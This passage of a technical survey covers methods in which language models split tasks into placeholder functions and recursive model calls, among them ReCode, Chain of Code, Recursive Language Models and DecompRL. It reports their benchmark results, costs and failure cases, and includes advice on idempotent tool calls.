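A placeholder can stand for a choice that depends on information the model doesn't have yet. In an example from WebShop, a simulated online shop, the plan ends with `exclude_or_buy(search_obs, detail_obs, instruction)`. The model writes the code for this function only after the program has opened the product page, so it can check the size and price before deciding whether to buy. In an example from ScienceWorld, which simulates simple experiments, the task is to mix green paint, but the agent starts in a bedroom. The code moves the agent to the art studio, looks around and calls `solve` again with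 the new description. The problem is no smaller, but the model now has the paint's location.

### Errors and the limit on depth

If the code crashes, ReCode sends the model the same placeholder again with the error message. The environment stays as the failed code left it, so if the agent picked up a clock before the crash, it is still holding the clock when the new code starts.

Many failed actions don't cause a crash. When an action has no effect, ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens." as ordinary text, and the Python program keeps running. The model's code has to check for that text, as it did in this example by examining the place more closely.

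ReCode also allows at most ten levels of placeholders, to stop the model from splitting a task forever. Yu and colleagues tested different limits with GPT-4o mini on ScienceWorld. Scores were best with limits between six and twelve, peaking at 43.2% with a limit of eight. The score with a limit of ten was 42.8%, so the exact choice within this range hardly matters. A low limit forces the model to write out long sequences of actions before it has seen enough, while a high one seems to let it break the task into too many fragments.

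The depth the model used varied by environment, averaging 1.9 levels in ALFWorld, 4.0 in WebShop and 5.6 in ScienceWorld on tasks outside the training set. Part of the difference probably comes from examples like the paint task, where each new look at the surroundings adds a level.

### ReCode's results

Yu and colleagues compared ReCode with four other methods, using the same model throughout. One was ReAct, in which the model alternates between a short thought and a single action and is given the whole history. The table shows the average reward as a percentage. ALFWorld gives either full reward or none for each task, while the other two environments give partial credit. "Unseen" tasks differ from those in the training set.

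| Model and method | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | WebShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, ReAct | 59.3 | 64.2 | 47.0 | 38.9 | 27.6 | 47.4 |
| GPT-4o mini, CodeAct | 72.1 | 85.1 | 22.7 | 18.4 | 21.4 | 43.9 |
| GPT-4o mini, ReCode | 83.6 | 96.3 | 42.8 | 41.2 | 40.0 | 60.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReAct | 85.7 | 85.1 | 24.7 | 25.6 | 39.7 | 52.2 |
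| Gemini 2.5 Flash, CodeAct | 52.9 | 63.4 | 23.9 | 20.6 | 43.7 | 40.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReCode | 90.0 | 96.3 | 54.4 | 43.8 | 46.6 | 66.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, ReAct | 90.7 | 88.1 | 68.5 | 61.8 | 22.9 | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, CodeAct | 51.4 | 59.7 | 36.0 | 27.9 | 36.5 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, ReCode | 95.7 | 94.8 | 50.2 | 50.2 | 55.1 | 69.2 |

ReCode had the highest average with every model, but its lead over ReAct shrank to under three points with DeepSeek-V3.1, the strongest of the three on these tasks. With that model, ReAct beat ReCode on ScienceWorld by 18 points on seen tasks and 12 on unseen ones. ReAct was also slightly ahead on the seen ScienceWorld tasks with GPT-4o mini. One possible reason is that an experiment can depend on a detail that seemed unimportant when it appeared. ReAct keeps that detail in its history, whereas ReCode has it only if the code saved it.

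CodeAct scored lower on average than ReAct with all three models, so writing actions as code was not enough to produce the gain. Splitting tasks was not enough either. ADaPT, which splits a task when necessary and has ReAct carry out the parts, averaged 35.7%, 48.3% and 33.4% with the three models. AdaPlanner, which writes its actions in Python in advance and revises them after feedback, averaged 50.3%, 47.2% and 54.2%. Yu and colleagues ran all the methods themselves with adapted prompts, and different prompts could change the ranking of the weaker methods.

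ReCode also cost less, averaging 0.19 cents per task with GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.90 cents for ReAct and 1.22 cents for CodeAct. ReAct calls the model for every action and sends the growing history each time, while a single ReCode call can produce a loop that carries out dozens of actions.

A separate test on a simulated robot arm compared ReCode with Code as Policies, which fills in every missing function before the robot moves. The primitives made small movements and rotations of the arm and opened its gripper. The table gives the success rate over 50 attempts at each task.

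| Method | GPT-4o mini, pick up a cube | GPT-4o mini, pull a cube | Gemini 2.5 Flash, pick up a cube | Gemini 2.5 Flash, pull a cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0% | 2% | 40% | 30% |
| Code as Policies | 34% | 34% | 82% | 44% |
| ReCode | 78% | 46% | 90% | 100% |

The lower two rows both use code and placeholders, so the difference between them is better evidence for filling in placeholders late than the comparison with ReAct is. ReCode's retries after errors may account for some of that difference.

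Yu and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, to use each method. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved the training tasks in all three styles, and the researchers kept the 40% of attempts with the highest rewards. After training, the small model averaged 70.4% with ReCode, 67.6% with ReAct and 55.8% with CodeAct. They then repeated the training for ScienceWorld with smaller shares of the attempts:

| Share of attempts kept | ReAct examples | ReAct score, seen tasks | ReCode examples | ReCode score, seen tasks |
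|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,094 | 34.1% | 688 | 44.9% |
| 20% | 6,320 | 36.3% | 1,713 | 55.3% |
| 30% | 9,488 | 47.5% | 2,499 | 57.6% |
| 40% | 12,833 | 60.3% | 3,500 | 59.9% |

ReCode learned more than ReAct from small amounts of data. Each ReCode example covers more of a task, but even measured in tokens, the largest ReAct set was almost four times the size of the largest ReCode set. With the most data, though, the two performed equally well. ReAct was still improving quickly at that point and ReCode had nearly stopped, so ReAct might have done better than ReCode with more data.

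### Primitives that can be wrong

Python's remainder operator does not make mistakes, but many tools do. In 2024, Ge, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Recursive Visual Programming*, applied placeholders to questions about pictures and videos. The primitives were vision models, with functions such as `find("surfboard")`, which returns the parts of an image that contain a surfboard, and `simple_query`, which answers a short question about an image. They added one more function, `recursive_query`, which takes a question and asks the language model to write a new program for it. Suppose the question is whether the surfboard in the water and the one in the sand are the same colour:

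```python
water = recursive_query(images,
    "Return a str, the colour of the surfboard in the water.")
sand = recursive_query(images,
    "Return a str, the colour of the surfboard in the sand.")
return "yes" if water == sand else "no"
```

When GPT-3.5 wrote a single program for a question like this, the program returned a colour instead of yes or no. The recursive system stops decomposing after ten levels. It also stops if a sub-question repeats the question the program was written to answer, and a vision model then answers it directly.

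Each sub-question begins with the type of its answer, here `str`, meaning text. Using the questions the model had chosen to split, Ge and colleagues tested how much stating the type matters. The GQA questions are about single images, and the COVR questions are about groups of images.

| Method | GQA | COVR |
|---|---|---|
| One program, no splitting | 56.0% | 60.7% |
| Splitting, type not stated | 55.3% | 53.6% |
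| Splitting, answer always text | 65.1% | 60.1% |
| Splitting, type stated in each sub-question | 70.2% | 67.9% |

Without a stated type, splitting was no better than a single program on GQA and worse on COVR. In one failure, the parent program needed a true or false value for whether there were black skateboards, but the new program returned the word "no". Python treats any non-empty text as true, so the parent would treat this as a yes. The mismatch is the same kind as the one between pairs and numbers in `find_factors`.

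The gains over whole datasets were much smaller, at about one point on GQA and COVR and up to 4.5 points on a set of questions about spatial relations. The model rarely split questions (3.6% of one GQA sample). Choosing more relevant examples for the prompt raised this to 14.9%, but overall accuracy fell by about a point. Questions that the model split took about twice as long and cost three times as much.

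Ge and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers to questions that had been split into parts. In 52% of them, the error came from a vision model. Another 22% came from faulty logic within a function and 18% from faulty logic between functions. Better decomposition could not have fixed about half of these errors unless it also checked the vision models' outputs.

### Calling tools from inside code

The leading AI companies now offer tool calls from code as a standard feature, though without placeholders. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of finding which of 20 employees had exceeded their travel budgets. If the model calls the tools one by one, more than 2,000 expense items enter its input and it has to add them up itself. With the new feature, it writes a Python script that fetches the expenses, adds them up and prints only the names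 and totals of employees over budget. This cuts the data the model has to read from about 200 kilobytes to one.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Programmatic tool calling*, the script runs in an isolated container and pauses whenever it calls a tool. The developer's software carries out the call and sends back the result, and the script continues. The model receives nothing until the script has finished.

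In Anthropic's early tests on complex research tasks, the feature cut average token use by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy on an internal test of knowledge retrieval rose from 25.6% to 28.5%. More recently, on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, the feature cut input tokens by about 38% and left accuracy unchanged. For customers' requests with 10 to 49 tools, the typical saving is 20% to 40%. These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, but they include a case where the feature did not help. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks that need only one or two calls per turn, scores stayed the same and costs rose by about 8%.

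OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a similar feature in which the model writes JavaScript. Both companies recommend calling tools directly when the model has to think about each result before choosing the next step. A finished script can't pause for the model to think, as a ReCode program does when it reaches a placeholder.

OpenAI also advises developers to specify the fields and types that each tool returns. If nobody knows the form of the result in advance, the model should call the tool directly and inspect what it returns. Ge and colleagues' results on stated types are consistent with this advice.

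### Repeating an action by accident

A script that uses a tool to change something can do damage before the model sees any output. OpenAI therefore recommends direct calls for anything that writes data or needs approval, and tells developers to require approval for high-impact actions whether the model calls the tool directly or through a script. Anthropic does not allow scripts to call its tools for controlling a computer or a web browser.

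Retries are a particular risk when a tool does something that shouldn't happen twice. In Anthropic's system, if a tool's result takes longer than about four minutes to arrive, the script gets a timeout error, and the model typically tries the call again. Repeating a database search is harmless, but if the tool was issuing a refund and the payment went through just after the script stopped waiting, the customer gets two refunds.

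An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an account's address is idempotent, but adding $20 to its balance is not. Anthropic suggests letting scripts call tools that are safe to retry in this sense, and OpenAI advises making tools idempotent wherever possible. One way to do this is to attach a unique key to each request, so that the receiving system ignores a second copy.

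*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), a study of agents that repeat actions by mistake, reviews several other remedies. One system wraps each tool in code that checks whether an action has already taken effect before retrying it, which reduced duplicates in tests with one model on two tasks. Others group actions into transactions, or compensate for a failed sequence with further actions, such as cancelling a booking. AgentRewind can return an agent's files and conversation to an earlier point, but it treats calls to outside services as irreversible. When it replays work, it takes the results of those calls from its log instead of making them again.

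## Calling the language model itself as a function

The vision models in *Recursive Visual Programming* were primitives that could be wrong. A language model can also serve as a primitive, which helps with sub-problems that nobody knows how to write as ordinary code. One example is deciding whether a sentence is sarcastic. A list of telltale words would often misfire, but a language model can usually tell by reading the sentence. The program can keep the loop and the count, and the body of the hard function can be a call to a model:

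```python
def is_sarcastic(comment: str) -> bool:
    """Decide whether the comment is sarcastic."""
    reply = ask_model("Is this sarcastic? Answer yes or no: " + comment)
    return reply == "yes"
```

count = sum(is_sarcastic(c) for c in comments)
```

`ask_model` sends text to a language model and returns its reply.

The model writes the body of `find_factors` once, before the program runs. Any mistake is in the code, where a test can find it, and a correct version stays correct for every later call. `is_sarcastic` calls the model again for each comment, so any call can go wrong while the program is running. Testing it on ten comments gives only a rough idea of how it will do on the next thousand, and the same comment may get a different answer on a later call. Every call also costs money. But one wrong answer from `is_sarcastic` does not affect the others, whereas a bug in `find_factors`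 can affect every call.

Mismatched types can produce wrong results here too. If the model replies "Yes." with a capital letter and a full stop, the comparison with "yes" fails, and the program counts the comment as sincere without reporting an error.

### How errors add up in a count

Suppose 20 of 200 comments are sarcastic. The model misses one sarcastic comment in ten and wrongly flags one sincere comment in twenty. On average, it finds 18 of the 20 sarcastic comments and wrongly flags 9 of the 180 sincere ones, so the program returns a count of 27. The model labels 94.5% of the comments correctly, but the count is 35% too high.

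A larger sample does not fix this. For *N* comments, of which a share *s* are sarcastic, with a miss rate *m* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the average error in the count is

$$N\,[(1-s)f - s\,m]$$

With 2,000 comments, the program reports about 270 instead of 200.

If misses and false alarms are equally common, at two of each per 200 comments, the count is right on average. The typical error grows only with the square root of the number of comments, from about 2 for 200 comments to about 6 for 2,000. But the count is exactly right only about one time in five for 200 comments and one time in fifteen for 2,000.

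Asking about each comment three times and taking the majority answer would lower the first count from 27 to about 21, but would take three times as many calls. As with functional consensus, this helps only if the mistakes vary from call to call.

Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) built the *Oolong* benchmark from tasks like this. In part of the benchmark, the model gets a long list of short, unlabelled texts and has to work out the labels, then count or compare them. A correct count earns 1 point, and each unit of error multiplies the score by 0.75, so answering 27 instead of 20 earns about 0.13. Most models scored below 50% on inputs of 128,000 tokens. Bertsch and colleagues had removed texts that were hard to label, and they found that the bottleneck was finding and combining the information. A program can do much of that work exactly. They acknowledge that, in theory, a system could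 solve these tasks by labelling each text in a separate call and adding up the labels in code.

### Chain of Code

*Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) is an early system that mixes the two kinds of function. The model writes a program that may call undefined functions, such as `is_sarcastic`, and the software runs it line by line in Python. If a line fails, the model receives the question, the earlier lines and the history of the variables, and writes what the variables should be after that line. Python then continues with the next line.

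For example, suppose a program sets `answer` to 0, adds `is_sarcastic("you don't say")` to it and then adds 1. Python runs the first line but fails on the second because `is_sarcastic` does not exist. The language model classifies the phrase as sarcastic, counts that as 1 and sets `answer` to 1. Python then runs the last line and gets 2.

No one writes a body for `is_sarcastic`. The model simulates the call, much as it did in the simulated condition of the experiment by Tong and colleagues, but only where Python cannot run the code. A misspelled variable name also causes an error, so the model would simulate that line too, and the bug would go unnoticed.

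Li and colleagues tested the method on BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks that range from arithmetic to judging film recommendations. OpenAI's 2022 model text-davinci-003 scored 55% when it answered directly and 72% with a chain of thought. The average human rater scored 68%. The table compares ways of running the programs the model wrote.

| What ran the program | Score |
|---|---|
| Python only, with a crash counted as a wrong answer | 48% |
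| The model only, giving just the final answer | 57% |
| The model only, writing out the variables as it went | 63% |
| Python, or the model for the whole program after a crash | 80% |
| The same, with the model writing out the variables | 82% |
| Python line by line, with the model filling in failed lines | 84% |

Python alone did badly because it failed almost all the language tasks. Both Python and the model were necessary, but switching between them line by line added only two points over handing the whole program to the model after a crash. The advantage over chain of thought came mostly from algorithmic tasks, and on language tasks the two were about equal. When the examples in the prompt came from other tasks, the lead shrank to six points, 61% against 55%, and a Google model scored 47% with either method.

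### Holding the input as a variable

A program that calls a model can also work through a text too long for the model to read at once. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab posted *Recursive Language Models* in December 2025 and have revised it since. Yang and colleagues use the same name for models that open new contexts in text, but here the model works through a Python program:

1. The software starts a Python session, stores the input in a variable called `context` and provides a function, `llm_query`, that calls a language model.
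2. The main model, called the root, learns how long the input is and how to read parts of it, but does not receive the whole text.
3. The root writes code to inspect the input, split it and call `llm_query` on the pieces.
4. The software runs the code and shows the root a shortened version of whatever it printed. The variables keep their full contents.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the root gives an answer or names a variable that holds one.

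An ordinary agent with a code tool and a tool for calling other models usually has the input in its own context and has to write out each call separately. A recursive language model can instead put the call inside a loop, so a few lines of code can start thousands of calls. Its answer can also be a variable, which lets the answer be longer than the model could write in one go.

In one published run, a counting task like the one with the comments, the input was a list of 3,182 general-knowledge questions. The root, Qwen3-Coder, had to determine whether questions asking for a description or abstract concept were more common than questions asking for a number. It read the first few lines, wrote and tested a function to label questions, then ran a loop that sent questions to the model in batches of 30 and added up the labels. The run made 382 calls and cost $0.38.

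The answer was correct, but the published loop covers only the first 1,000 questions, although the instructions said not to estimate. Checking only some of the questions can be enough to compare two labels, but an exact count requires checking all of them.

In another run, the root had to list pairs of users who met certain conditions. By the end of its first step, it had stored a full list of pairs in a variable. It then repeatedly checked the list and redid the work with new calls, and finally wrote out a different, incorrect answer itself. The run cost $1.12.

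### Results on long inputs

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested the method on four tasks. CodeQA asks multiple-choice questions about software projects, and BrowseComp+ asks questions whose answers are scattered over 1,000 documents. The other two were one part of Oolong and their own variant, Oolong-Pairs, in which the answer is a list of pairs. GPT-5 could read at most 272,000 tokens, so a score of 0 on BrowseComp+ means only that the input did not fit. In the GPT-5 runs, the smaller GPT-5 mini answered the sub-calls.

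| Method | CodeQA (up to 4.2M tokens) | BrowseComp+ (6M to 11M) | Oolong (131K) | Oolong-Pairs (32K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, summarising as it reads | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, variable but no sub-calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5, variable and sub-calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder alone | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
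| Qwen3-Coder, variable but no sub-calls | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder, variable and sub-calls | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |

On CodeQA and BrowseComp+, keeping the input in a variable produced nearly all the gain. The root could search the text with code and read only the relevant parts. Sub-calls added three or four points for GPT-5 and lowered the scores of Qwen3-Coder.

The sub-calls mattered more on the two Oolong tasks, where almost every line needs a label. Without them, the root had to guess labels from keywords, and GPT-5 did worse on Oolong than when it read the whole input. However, the samples are small. Oolong had 50 questions here, so the 12.5-point gain over GPT-5 alone amounts to about six questions, and Oolong-Pairs had only 20.

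The typical run cost less than giving GPT-5 the whole input, but a few very long runs raised the average. On Oolong, the average was $0.43 per question, compared with $0.14 for GPT-5 alone.

### Long reasoning and training

The latest version of the paper also covers problems that need long reasoning. Each problem in LongCoT-mini is made up of many sub-problems that depend on each other. The table gives the percentage of problems GPT-5.2 solved with and without hints on how to split them.

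| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | GPT-5.2 alone, with hints | Recursive | Recursive, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 26.0 | 37.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 27.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 32.0 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 19.1 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 30.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| All subjects | 38.7 | 28.6 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

Without hints, the recursive system did far better on logic and chess but much worse on maths and computer science. The hints told the root to have one call list the sub-problems and their dependencies, then solve each sub-problem in a separate call. The root had to check every answer and store it in a Python dictionary before using it in a later call. The hints also told it not to do any mathematics in Python, which is the opposite of PAL's approach.

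The hints hurt GPT-5.2's performance when it worked alone, so the plan by itself does not explain the gain. But people wrote the plan for this kind of problem, so the 65.6% doesn't measure how well a model would split up such problems without help.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab also trained Qwen3-8B on about 1,000 examples of Qwen3-Coder acting as the root, taken from unrelated tasks. They trained only the root's part, since answering a sub-call is an ordinary language model task. They first corrected some of the examples, because Qwen3-Coder had misused the marker for a final answer in 16% of its turns. After training, Qwen3-8B improved from 24% to 32% on Oolong and from 2% to 14% on BrowseComp+, and ran more than three times as fast.

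### How deep the recursion should go

In the results so far, the sub-calls went to a model without its own Python session, which is recursion depth 1. At depth 2, a sub-call can start its own session and call models from there.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of the study with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and added a recursion depth of 2. One task, S-NIAH, was to find a single phrase in a long text. The other, Oolong, had inputs of about 1,000 to 65,000 tokens, shorter than those in the original study.

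| System | DeepSeek, S-NIAH | Kimi, S-NIAH | DeepSeek, Oolong | Kimi, Oolong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 |
| Depth 1 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 42.1 | 60.0 |
| Depth 2 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 33.7 | 55.0 |

On S-NIAH, DeepSeek averaged 3.6 seconds on its own, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Kimi took up to 545.5 seconds per question at depth 2. Turning on recursion raised token use and cost by orders of magnitude. Going from depth 1 to depth 2 sometimes reduced token use, as with DeepSeek on S-NIAH (from 25,200 to 20,100), and Wang suggests that some runs were crashing early or getting stuck in loops.

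In one run, DeepSeek had to find "magic numbers" hidden in a text. At depth 2 it instead listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics. In another run, Kimi answered with a Python `print` statement instead of the number. DeepSeek also took 741.5 seconds on one Oolong question, repeatedly checking answers it already had.

Wang ran each condition once, on 20 questions, so DeepSeek's fall from 85% to 70% on S-NIAH is a difference of three questions, and Kimi's from 60% to 55% is about one. The increase from 0% to 42.1% is misleading because the baseline mostly measured formatting. Wang notes that DeepSeek on its own had found the answers but wrote long explanations instead of using the required format. The slowdown is much too large to be chance, but part of it may come from the original implementation, in which each call had to wait for the previous one to finish.

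Deeper recursion had more mixed results in the original study's newer runs. With Qwen3-Coder, going from depth 1 to depth 2 cut the Oolong score from 48.0 to 26.0 but raised the BrowseComp+ score from 44.7 to 68.0. At depth 3 the scores were 32.0 and 68.7. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab attribute the losses to syntax errors, which Qwen3-Coder makes often and which spread when the sub-calls also write code. GPT-5 makes fewer of these errors, and GPT-5 with deeper recursion outperformed every other method they tried on Oolong-Pairs.

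Yang and colleagues prove in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* that recursion with a fixed number of levels adds no more power than managing a single context well, for instance by summarising it, while deeper recursion adds more. The theorem concerns what a suitable model could compute, whereas both experiments measure how often current models make mistakes. ReCode did best with much higher depth limits, but those limits are not comparable, because each of its levels expands a step of a plan rather than starting a new session.

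### Who writes the loop

When the root writes its own loops, it must also write code to handle failed calls, badly formatted replies and parallel calls. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) moves this work into fixed software. The model names a file of items, a prompt and the form each answer must take. A built-in operator then calls a model on every item, up to 16 at a time, and asks again if a reply has the wrong form. This check would catch the "Yes." that broke `is_sarcastic`, but not a wrong "yes" for a sincere comment. The model still writes ordinary code to add up the results.

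Ehrlich and Blackman compare the change to programmers' move in the 1970s from jumping freely between lines of code to using structured loops, which Dijkstra had urged. Their company's coding agent beat Anthropic's Claude Code on Oolong at every input length from 32,000 to a million tokens when both used Claude Opus 4.6.

Sub-calls can also be full agents. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 writes a script that starts many agents, each with its own files and code tools. This scored 81.4% on 199 Oolong questions, compared with 59.2% when GPT-5 read the whole input, 64.4% when it ran as a recursive language model and 71.8% when it ran as a single coding agent. The single agent labels the texts mostly by matching keywords, so its lead over the recursive language model conflicts with the finding that Oolong needs sub-calls. However, the two studies used different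 samples of questions, and Lumer and colleagues took the three lower scores from earlier work. Even the full agents scored 69.3% when the answer was a count, but above 86% for each of comparisons, labels and user names.

Removing the code shows what the program contributes. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, gave models only two tools, one to read part of a document and one to start a copy of themselves on a subtask. Models without special training used these tools badly. GPT-5.4 sometimes passed the whole question unchanged to a copy of itself, and Claude Opus 4.6 cost over $300 to run on a 100-question test and still overcounted items.

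After training, Qwen3.6-35B roughly matched GPT-5.4 on Oolong inputs longer than 40,000 tokens while reading 8,000 tokens at a time. But each copy of the model had to combine the counts from the copies below it in words rather than code, and mistakes in labelling and adding built up as documents grew. Python would have added the counts exactly at any length. When the task was to find the most common words, the model's score fell from 100% at 10,000 tokens to 18% at 320,000 because the copies lost information as they combined their counts.

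## Training models to decompose

Models often do worse when a prompt tells them to split a problem than when they write the whole solution. *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on competition mathematics. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 5.6% with a chain of thought and 0.4% when it first listed sub-problems and then worked through them. Qwen3-4B, a newer model, fell from 42.7% to 40.2%. Placeholder functions also lowered scores when Decugis and colleagues tried them without training models to use them, probably because models have mostly practised writing complete answers. Training can give models practice at decomposing, but they also tend to drift back to undivided answers during training.

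### Two copies, trained in turn

DecompRL, which Decugis and colleagues at Meta published in July 2026, trains two copies of one model by reinforcement learning. One copy, the splitter, reads a contest problem and writes up to six placeholder functions. The other copy, the writer, receives the problem, all the placeholders and the name of one function. It writes that function's body assuming the others work.

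The writer produces eight versions of each function, and the software recombines them as Parsel does. During training, it tests up to 512 randomly chosen combinations per decomposition. A program scores 1 if it passes all the problem's hidden tests and 0 otherwise.

The splitter trains first, for 30,000 steps, while the writer stays frozen. Then the writer trains while the splitter stays frozen. If both changed at once, a drop in the score could come from either. When Decugis and colleagues trained both together, using Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model, the outputs lost their variety and the method stopped improving.

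Most of the benefit may come from training the splitter. With Llama 3.1 8B, skipping the writer's training did not reduce the share of problems solved in ten attempts. This fits with what Zelikman and colleagues suspected, that Parsel's weak point was the outline.

### Credit for one function

The reward is for a whole program, but training has to raise or lower the probability of individual function bodies. A correct `find_factors` gets no reward in a program whose `sum_common` is broken. DecompRL therefore calculates a function body's credit by taking the score of all the programs and subtracting a leave-one-out baseline, which is the score of only the programs that do not use that body.

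Suppose the common-factors program has eight versions of each of its three functions, which makes 512 possible programs. Two versions of `find_factors`, two of `sum_common` and three of the parent are correct, so 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 programs work, or 2.3%. Without one of the correct versions of `find_factors`, 6 of the remaining 448 programs work, or 1.3%, so that version gets a credit of +0.010. Leaving out a wrong version instead removes 64 programs that fail and none that work. The share that work rises to 2.7%, so the wrong version gets a credit of −0.003.

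Each version's score here comes from 64 programs instead of one, so a bad partner matters less. Decugis and colleagues prove that a training signal computed from all the combinations is never noisier than one computed from eight separate programs. Giving credit to single functions also assumes that a version's correctness doesn't depend on its partners. Decugis and colleagues ran every combination for 20 decompositions, and this assumption held exactly in 17 of them.

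### Between the average and the best

The example scored a set of programs by its average reward. The average suits a model that will get one attempt, but it gives very little credit for the first success on a hard problem. Going from no working programs to one adds 0.002 to the average, the same as going from 300 to 301.

Scoring the set by its best program has the opposite problem. The score is 1 if any program works, so a correct version of a function gets credit only if every working program uses it. If two versions of `find_factors` are correct, neither gets credit. This would happen very often, since hundreds of programs share a few functions.

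Decugis and colleagues use a function that lies between the two:

$$\text{logmeanexp}_\beta(r_1,\dots,r_n)=\beta\,\log\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{r_i/\beta}\right)$$

Here $r_1$ to $r_n$ are the rewards of the *n* programs. The score is close to the average reward when β is very large and close to the highest reward when β is near zero. For Qwen 2.5 7B they chose β = 0.07, which gives a score of 0.56 if one of 512 programs works, 0.74 if twelve work and 0.95 if 256 work. The first working program raises the score the most, and each later doubling of the number of working programs adds about 0.05.

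The table shows the credit a version of `find_factors` gets under each way of scoring. In the middle row, only one version of `find_factors` is correct, so 6 programs work instead of 12.

| Version of `find_factors` | Average | logmeanexp, β = 0.07 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two correct versions | +0.010 | +0.039 | 0 |
| The only correct version | +0.012 | +0.689 | +1 |
| A wrong version, when two are correct | −0.003 | −0.009 | 0 |

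Averaging gives a rare find and a common one nearly the same credit. With logmeanexp, the rare find gets about 18 times as much credit as the common one, which still gets some. The splitter gets credit in the same way. It proposes eight decompositions per problem, and the software leaves out all the programs from one decomposition at a time.

In tests on the Code World Model, scoring closer to the average eventually made the rewards collapse. When a plain mean replaced the leave-one-out baseline, rewards were much lower and levelled off early.

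### Scores by token budget

Decugis and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 279 recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench. They let each method generate the same number of tokens and counted a problem as solved if any candidate program passed the hidden tests. GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, compares each attempt with the average for the same problem. The pass@8 method rewards the model for solving a problem at least once in eight attempts.

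| Tokens per problem | Untrained, whole programs | GRPO, whole programs | pass@8, whole programs | DecompRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 16% | 29% | 27% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 21% | 32% | 31% | 25% |
| 50,000 | 30% | 38% | 39% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 33% | 40% | 41% | 44% |
| 500,000 | 39% | 44% | 46% | 48% |

One DecompRL attempt takes about 4,000 tokens, because it includes a decomposition and eight versions of every function. A GRPO program takes about 550. At small budgets, DecompRL therefore gets one or two attempts while GRPO gets ten or twenty. DecompRL catches up with GRPO at around 50,000 tokens. At 100,000, it leads GRPO by four percentage points, or about 11 problems, and at 500,000 it leads the best whole-program method by two points, or about six problems. These small margins depend on having a reliable test for picking the right program out of thousands.

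To get 512 candidates for one problem, DecompRL generates about 4,000 tokens, while whole-program sampling generates about 198,000, roughly 50 times as many. But the total time falls by only 15%, because running the programs takes most of it.

The comparison also makes the method look slightly better than it is, since ordinary reinforcement learning does not test 512 programs per problem. The whole-program baselines tested 16 and took 479 seconds per problem in total, while DecompRL took about 11,900 seconds, or 25 times as long. DecompRL levelled off after one pass through the training problems and the baselines after three, which offsets some of the difference.

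### Drifting back to one program

On the easy problems in LiveCodeBench, DecompRL did worse than the starting model did when writing whole programs. Decugis and colleagues call the drop in performance from dividing a program a "format tax". They attribute it partly to training data in which many solutions contain no functions and partly to later training that rewards complete answers. They did not examine the data their own starting models had learned from, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

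Training makes models better at solving problems with placeholder functions. With a budget of about 4,000 tokens, it raised Qwen 2.5 7B from 11% to 18% and the Code World Model from 11.9% to 27.8%. But it also made the splitter propose fewer and fewer functions, because a program with fewer separately written parts has fewer ways to go wrong. A decomposition with a single function is just an ordinary program, so if the trend continues, there will be no parts left to recombine.

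This erodes the advantage the method depends on. Among Llama models that did about equally well with ten decompositions per problem, those that wrote larger decompositions did better with 100. A bonus for writing more functions did not help, because the model learned to write them just to get the bonus. Alternating between the two copies delayed the drift. The role of β is unclear, since Decugis and colleagues report in one place that lowering it delays the drift and in another that lowering it speeds the drift up.

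Proposing more functions does not necessarily make a decomposition better. In one published example, the trained Qwen model proposed six functions for finding the smallest number that is at least *n* and has only ones in binary, such as 7 for 5. One was `main`, which it described as a placeholder for any additional logic, and the sketch of the top function called only two of the others. A single Python expression, `2 ** n.bit_length() - 1`, solves the task.

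Decugis and colleagues propose using DecompRL to search extensively for solutions to problems an ordinary model never solves, then using those solutions to train a model that writes whole programs in one attempt. They did not run this pipeline. They do not present DecompRL as a replacement for ordinary reinforcement learning, which they consider more efficient when the starting model is already strong.

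### Splitting in words

Liang and colleagues trained a model to split mathematics problems into sub-problems written in ordinary language. For each problem, the model writes four lists of at least three sub-problems. It then makes eight attempts per list to work through the sub-problems and answer the original question. The sub-problems have no known answers, so an attempt earns a reward only if its final answer is right. A list earns nothing if all its attempts fail and another list leads to a correct answer.

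The model had to write at least three sub-problems because, without a minimum, it stopped producing useful ones and went back to solving the problem directly. The same drift occurred in DecompRL, with a different format and different problems.

The table gives average pass@1 on four sets of competition problems.

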